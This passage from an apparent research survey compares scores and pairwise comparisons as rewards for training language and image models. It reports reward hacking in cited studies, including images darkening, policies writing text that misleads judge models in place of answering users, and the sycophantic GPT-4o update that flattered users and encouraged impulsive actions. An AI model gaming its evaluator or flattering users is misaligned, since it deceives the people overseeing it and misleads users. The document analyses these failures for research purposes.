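The KL penalty weakens the majority's control. If A and B were the only answers, a 51% majority for A with β at 0.008 would multiply the odds of A by about 3.5, and the policy would still sometimes give B. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a third objective, in which each group's influence is proportional to its size. That seems fairer than letting 51% decide matters of taste, but it would be a poor rule for factual questions, because a policy shouldn't give a wrong answer 49% of the time because 49% of raters believe it.

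### What distortion results prove

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the methods by how well they satisfy users on average. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. A user prefers y to y′ with probability σ(s × difference in utility), where a larger s means more reliable choices. The distortion of a method is its worst case of this ratio:

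distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy

With unlimited users but only one comparison from each, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

which is 2.53 when s is 5. The reason is that comparisons can hide strong minority preferences. Suppose 20% of users have a utility of 1 for answer A and 0 for everything else, while the other 80% have a utility of 0 for A and 0.1 for everything else. With s at 5, the minority almost always chooses A, and the majority chooses against it only 62% of the time, because they hardly care. The votes balance and every pair splits evenly. A's average utility is 0.20 and that of the other answers is 0.08, but nothing in the votes distinguishes A from the rest.

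| Method, with s = 5 | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| RLHF and DPO | More than 2.53, at most 6.4 | Can grow exponentially with s |

Nash learning therefore has the best guarantee any method can have under these conditions, but its policy may still achieve only 39% of the possible average utility.

The exponential result for RLHF comes from an extreme case. Suppose s is 10 and the answers are A, B and C. Nearly all users have utilities of 0.1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, while 3 in 10,000 value only B. C appears in the comparisons about 22,000 times as often as A or B, but the starting model almost never writes it, and the KL limit prevents the policy from switching to it. The reward model learns about A and B almost entirely from comparisons with C, which they rarely win. B wins slightly more often than A because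 a few users value only B, so RLHF chooses B over A, although A's average utility is more than 300 times as high. Nash learning compares A with B directly and avoids this mistake.

A developer would normally create a far smaller mismatch than this between the comparisons and the starting model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF's distortion can get when the compared answers come from the starting model. Their results are also about worst cases, so they don't show that Nash learning usually satisfies users better. In the 51-to-49 example above, Nash learning does worse than a scalar reward.

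## How the choice of reward changes the trained model

A project that replaces absolute scores with comparisons usually also changes the judge model, what the judge reads or the training algorithm, so the comparisons may explain only part of any improvement in the policy. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a better-controlled experiment that keeps the scores fixed and changes only how training uses them, although it trains a model to generate images instead of text.

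### The same scores used in two ways

Pref-GRPO is the round-robin method that served as a baseline for ArenaFlow. Wang and colleagues developed it for FLUX.1-dev, an open model that turns text into images, and trained with GRPO on eight images per prompt. They used three rewards:

- the score that a reward model called UnifiedReward gives each image on its own
- each image's win rate within its group, where the image with the higher UnifiedReward score wins
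- each image's win rate according to a judge model, UnifiedReward-Think, that looks at two images together

When UnifiedReward scores were used as the reward, they kept rising while the images grew unnaturally dark. Training on scores from HPSv2 instead produced oversaturated colours, and image quality collapsed after about 160 steps. Converting the UnifiedReward scores into win rates appears to have greatly reduced the darkening, judging by the paper's example images, but the paper includes no brightness measurements.

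| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 |
| Scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 |
| Win rates from the comparison judge | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 |

UniGenBench and GenEval check whether an image contains what the prompt describes, while PickScore predicts which images people would like. PickScore rose even when the images darkened, so it evidently did not detect the problem.

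The second and third rows use the same reward model, so the difference between them shows the effect of relative rewards. On UniGenBench, which measures how well images follow prompts, that difference is only 0.7 of the 5.8 points the full method gained over using scores. The other 5.1 points came with a different judge, which sees both images and reasons before it decides. Wang and colleagues call the relative objective the key stabilising factor, which may be true of the darkening but not of most of the gain in following prompts.

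Their explanation for the darkening is also incomplete. Like ArenaRL, they blame GRPO for magnifying tiny gaps between scores, and they argue that win rates avoid this by being more spread out. But GRPO standardises win rates too, so the advantages end up with the same overall size.

Converting scores to win rates changes how GRPO divides the update among the images. Suppose seven images score from 3.00 to 3.06 in equal steps and an unusually dark one scores 3.50. With scores, the dark image gets an advantage of 2.63 and the next best gets −0.18. With win rates, they get 1.53 and 1.09. The dark image still comes first, so the bias toward dark images remains, but that image no longer dominates the update. If this is the main reason win rates reduce reward hacking, they slow it without removing its cause, and a longer run might still end in dark images.

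*ReinDriveGen* (2026) reports a similar result for generated driving videos. The researchers trained on five unusual scenarios, such as a vehicle rolling over, for 200 steps each. To compare rewards, they replaced win rates with separate scores and kept all other settings the same. Training with win rates produced vehicles with better shapes, textures and lighting, but the evidence again consists of example pictures.

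Neither experiment shows how much conversion would help with text. A reward model that ranks longer answers higher in every group would still train a policy to write longer answers, because conversion keeps the answers in the same order.

The closest counterpart for text is *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), or QRPO, which trains on a fixed set of answers instead of using GRPO. An answer's reward is the share of the starting model's answers to the same prompt that score the same or lower. This reward is a win rate against the starting model's answers, calculated from scores, although the paper presents QRPO as a method for absolute rewards because training needs no pairs of answers.

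QRPO had a higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 than REBEL, which trains on the difference between two answers' scores from the same reward model. QRPO led by 3.7 to 10.3 points in all four combinations of model and dataset. The two methods also use different losses, so the gain may not come from the conversion.

### Judges that the policy learns to mislead

A relative reward can be no better than the judge that makes the comparisons. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used both scores and comparisons to test how reliable judges remain when a policy trains against them for a long time.

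The researchers used a strong open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce those scores. Some of these small judges gave a score immediately, while others were trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The researchers then used the small judges to train policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps and had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

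Every policy trained with a judge that did not reason before scoring ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the strong judge rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty or a written list of criteria for each prompt.

Policies trained with judges that had learned the strong judge's reasoning also scored well with the strong judge. Their scores improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then suddenly improved fast. The researchers read more than 100 answers from one of these policies and found that it had learned to write text that misled judges into giving high scores, instead of doing what the user had asked. They rewrote the strong judge's instructions several times to counter this, without success.

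A judge's agreement with the strong judge on ordinary answers did not predict any of this. Agreement here is Krippendorff's α.

| Small judge | Agreement | Policy's final score from the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria | 0.897 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the strong judge's examples | 0.860 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the strong judge | 0.859 | High, from misleading text |
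| 8B, reasoning learned from the strong judge | 0.893 | High, from misleading text |

The third and fourth judges agreed with the strong judge almost equally often, but the policies trained against them turned out very different. Training moves a policy toward answers unlike those in the test set, so agreement on the test set doesn't show how a judge will evaluate them.

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with round-robin comparisons, using an 8-billion-parameter judge and a Llama policy of the same size. The judge picked the same winner as the strong judge 90.0% of the time without reasoning and 94.8% of the time with it. As in the experiment with scores, the judge without reasoning led to severe reward hacking, and the judge with reasoning led to a policy that won by misleading judges.

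These policies also did very well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with a baseline model's. The scores below include the benchmark's style correction.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 8B, trained on comparisons | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 8B, trained on scores | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

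An 8-billion-parameter model that often ignored the request thus appeared to match o3. The gap between the two Llama policies on hard prompts may arise because a policy trained to mislead a judge in comparisons is especially good at getting undeserved high scores on a benchmark that also uses comparisons. The gap is not evidence that comparisons produce better answers. Judge size could also explain part of it, since the judge that gave scores had 4 billion parameters and the one that made comparisons had 8 billion.

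Training on comparisons took about six times as long on the same hardware, so the researchers did not run it at a larger scale. The slowdown depends heavily on the judge. In Pref-GRPO, computing the rewards for a training step with groups of eight took 7 seconds with comparisons and 3 with scores. With groups of sixteen, it took 22 seconds with comparisons and 5 with scores. Bai and colleagues chose absolute scores for policy training partly because scoring is faster, which allows larger groups. They also worried that comparisons would give the policy contradictory feedback, because verdicts can change with the order of the two images, so they used comparisons only to train the reward model.

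### Length

Longer answers are the best-documented side effect of RLHF, and they appeared long before policies were trained on win rates. *RRM* (2024), unrelated to the comparison judge of the same name, examined preference data in which the longer answer was preferred in about 60% of pairs. Policies trained with a reward model that learned from those data in the ordinary way wrote longer answers than policies whose reward model learned from data with more balanced lengths.

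Balancing the data doesn't always stop a reward model from favoring longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) tracked a reward model's confidence in ranking each training pair and found it was highest where the longer answer was preferred. According to the paper, length is an easy feature to learn, so the model learns it at the expense of subtler ones.

These reward models learned from comparisons, but comparisons may not be the cause of their bias towards long answers, since a rater who likes long answers can also give them higher ratings. Comparisons also don't always favour longer answers. Bansal and colleagues found no clear difference in average length between preferred and rejected answers, although they had capped the answers at 128 tokens, which left little room for a difference.

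Wei and colleagues argue that comparing answers reduces the preference for wordiness found in scalar reward models, and give this as a reason for their design. They don't support the claim with a measurement, and their training also penalised answers of the wrong length. SERL and MiniMax also trained on comparisons, and both needed safeguards against answers growing longer.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* claims the opposite. The researchers trained policies in four ways with the same reward model, ArmoRM, which its developers had corrected for length bias. DPO and its variant SimPO used only which of two answers scored higher. REBEL used the difference between the two scores, and QRPO used the share of reference answers that scored no higher than a given answer. To check whether training had favoured longer answers, the researchers compared each answer's length with how much more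 likely the trained policy had become to write it. Longer answers tended to have larger increases in likelihood with DPO and SimPO, but length and likelihood gain were hardly related with QRPO and REBEL.

The researchers suggest that turning scores into winners and losers throws away the reward model's correction for length. That can't be the whole explanation, because QRPO used a single reference answer per prompt on the dataset behind this result, so its reward was also just a win or a loss.

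The finding also concerns which answers training favoured, not how long the answers were on average. The gap between the raw and length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval roughly indicates average length, because long answers inflate the raw rate. After training on that dataset, the gap was 5.9 points for QRPO and 6.0 for DPO. After training the same Llama model on the other dataset, QRPO had a raw win rate of 65.6% and an adjusted one of 49.8%, a gap of 15.8 points, which suggests that its answers there were long.

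### Style and variety

There is little direct evidence about how the choice of reward affects a model's style. Jia and colleagues found that a policy trained with a scalar reward model praised its own answers far more than one trained on comparisons, but the two policies also differed in other ways.

Variety matters in creative work, where a user may ask for several versions of the same thing. Reinforcement learning usually reduces variety, because training makes a few successful kinds of answer more likely and all the others less likely. Using comparisons as rewards doesn't obviously prevent this, because two nearly identical answers can both beat the rest of the group, and both then become more likely.

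*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small models trained to play fictional characters. Its method splits each group of answers into random pairs, and a judge compares each pair in both orders. If the verdict changes with the order, the pair is excluded from training. Otherwise, the winning answer gets a fixed reward, reduced if the answer is longer than the shortest winner in the group, and the losing answer gets a fixed penalty.

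A second reward encourages variety. The method converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and gives a larger reward to answers whose embeddings are further from their subgroup's average. It gives no variety reward if the embeddings in the subgroup are all about equally far from that average. GRPO then standardises the sum of the two rewards.

The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The number of clusters is how many groups the answers fall into when a program sorts them by meaning. The last two columns are scores for staying in character and for answering general questions well.

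| Reward | Clusters | In character | General answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 3.28 | 4.04 | 3.11 |
| Scores | 1.98 | 4.88 | 2.51 |
| Comparisons | 1.84 | 4.97 | 2.81 |
| Comparisons and variety | 2.27 | 4.99 | 2.60 |
| Scores and variety | 7.67 | 4.22 | 2.72 |

Switching from scores to comparisons did not preserve variety, and the number of clusters fell slightly. The separate reward for variety increased variety, but not to the untrained model's level. Every kind of training made the general answers worse.

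When the variety reward was combined with scores, the trained model's answers formed more than twice as many clusters as the untrained model's, but they stayed in character much less well. Cao and colleagues conclude that comparisons keep the search for variety tied to the task. A simpler explanation is the balance between the two rewards. GRPO standardises their sum, so the reward with the wider spread has more influence. If most scores were close together, the variety reward would dominate. This is less likely with comparisons, because a win and a loss are always far apart. A smaller weight on variety might have made scores work as well as comparisons, but Cao and colleagues tested different weights only with comparisons.

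On two smaller models, the full method also produced more clusters than GRPO with scores (3.02 against 2.39, and 2.04 against 1.39). Models graded the answers in these experiments, and no humans checked whether the extra variety was interesting or just odd.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

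*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's account of why an update to GPT‑4o made the model sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says that such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and that the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

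A thumbs-up is an absolute score on a two-point scale. It comes from the same user the model may flatter, usually before that user knows whether the advice was good. If agreeing with users gets even slightly more approval on average, a policy can learn to agree more. A thumbs-down is still useful because, according to OpenAI, it usually means something went wrong.

The episode doesn't show that absolute scores are a worse reward than comparisons. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used feedback, its memory of earlier conversations and how recent its training data was, and suspects that the changes together caused the problem. It did not train a version on comparisons made by the same users, who might also have preferred the more agreeable of two answers. It also doesn't say whether the main reward came from scores or comparisons.

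OpenAI's tests before release give some reason to doubt that comparisons would have helped. Its usual trials with a small number of users measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, usage, and preferences between answers shown side by side. The trials of this update suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and had no test specifically for sycophancy.

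Judge models have a similar weakness. Tripathi and colleagues found that flattery and other distractors changed judges' comparisons far more often than their scores. They did not use the judges to train a policy, so it remains unknown which format would make a trained policy more flattering.

### Grading a policy by the standard that trained it

OpenAI's trials were unlikely to expose a problem with thumbs-up feedback, because that feedback was both a reward in training and a measure of success. Research on comparisons often has the same flaw. Researchers train a policy to win comparisons under one judge model, then report its win rate under a similar one. If both judges tend to pick responses with confident introductions, the policy can learn to write them and appear to improve.

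Using a different judge for the final test helps, but in experiments by Liu and colleagues, policies trained against small Qwen3 judges still misled GPT-4.1. The test's format, absolute scores or comparisons, can also favour one of the policies, and changing only the judge doesn't remove that effect. Bansal and colleagues tested for it by having people grade the same answers in both formats.

One study trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 Turbo and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers that Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, had written to each of 553 prompts. People graded the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model, either by comparing the two directly or by rating each one separately. The table shows how many percentage points higher the win rate was for each reward model's choices than for a randomly chosen Alpaca answer.

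| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |

Comparisons appear to produce a much better policy in the first column, but the second column shows no real difference. A shared judge can't explain this, because GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the training judgments and people did the grading. The pattern also remained when the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons before training, so the loss can't be the only cause. People and models may both notice different things when they see two answers together than when they see one alone.

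The result is suggestive but not conclusive. With 553 prompts, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 3 points, so the 5.9-point lead in the first column is only about two standard errors. The main experiment also selected answers instead of training a policy with reinforcement learning, and such training could exploit a reward model much further.

The most informative studies therefore grade policies with people, or with tests that don't ask a model which of two answers is better.

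| Study | Who or what graded the policies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Tournament Style RL* | People who did not know which method wrote each answer | Preferred training on comparisons with references |
| Jia and colleagues | People comparing pieces of creative writing | 28 wins for comparisons, 18 for scores, 120 ties |
| Wang and colleagues | A model checking details of each image | 69.5 for comparisons, 63.6 for scores |
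| ArenaRL, writing tasks | A model scoring each text separately | 80.3 for comparisons, 73.6 for scores |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mathematics, science and programming tests | 53.5 for comparisons, 51.3 for scores, each added to a program's checks |
| Xu and colleagues | Tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming | Gains for comparisons on six of eight public tests, losses on two |
| Song and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions | Averaged scores beat both comparison judges |

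Human judgments partly support the image result. Five people checked 400 of the details that the grading model had assessed, and its verdict matched the majority's 83% of the time. Training with RRC's comparisons also gave better results than training with a scalar reward model on WildBench, which scores each answer separately.

Tests with right answers are the hardest to game, but they measure little about style, tact or honesty. They also can't show why a method worked. Xu and colleagues attribute their gains in reasoning to less reward hacking, but they didn't measure reward hacking in either policy. A more accurate judge could have produced the same gains.

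Human graders avoid the quirks of a particular judge model. But in both studies with human graders, people compared answers, the same format used to train the favoured policy. Neither study asked people to rate the trained policies' answers one at a time. Bansal and colleagues found that the advantage of comparisons disappeared when answers were rated that way.
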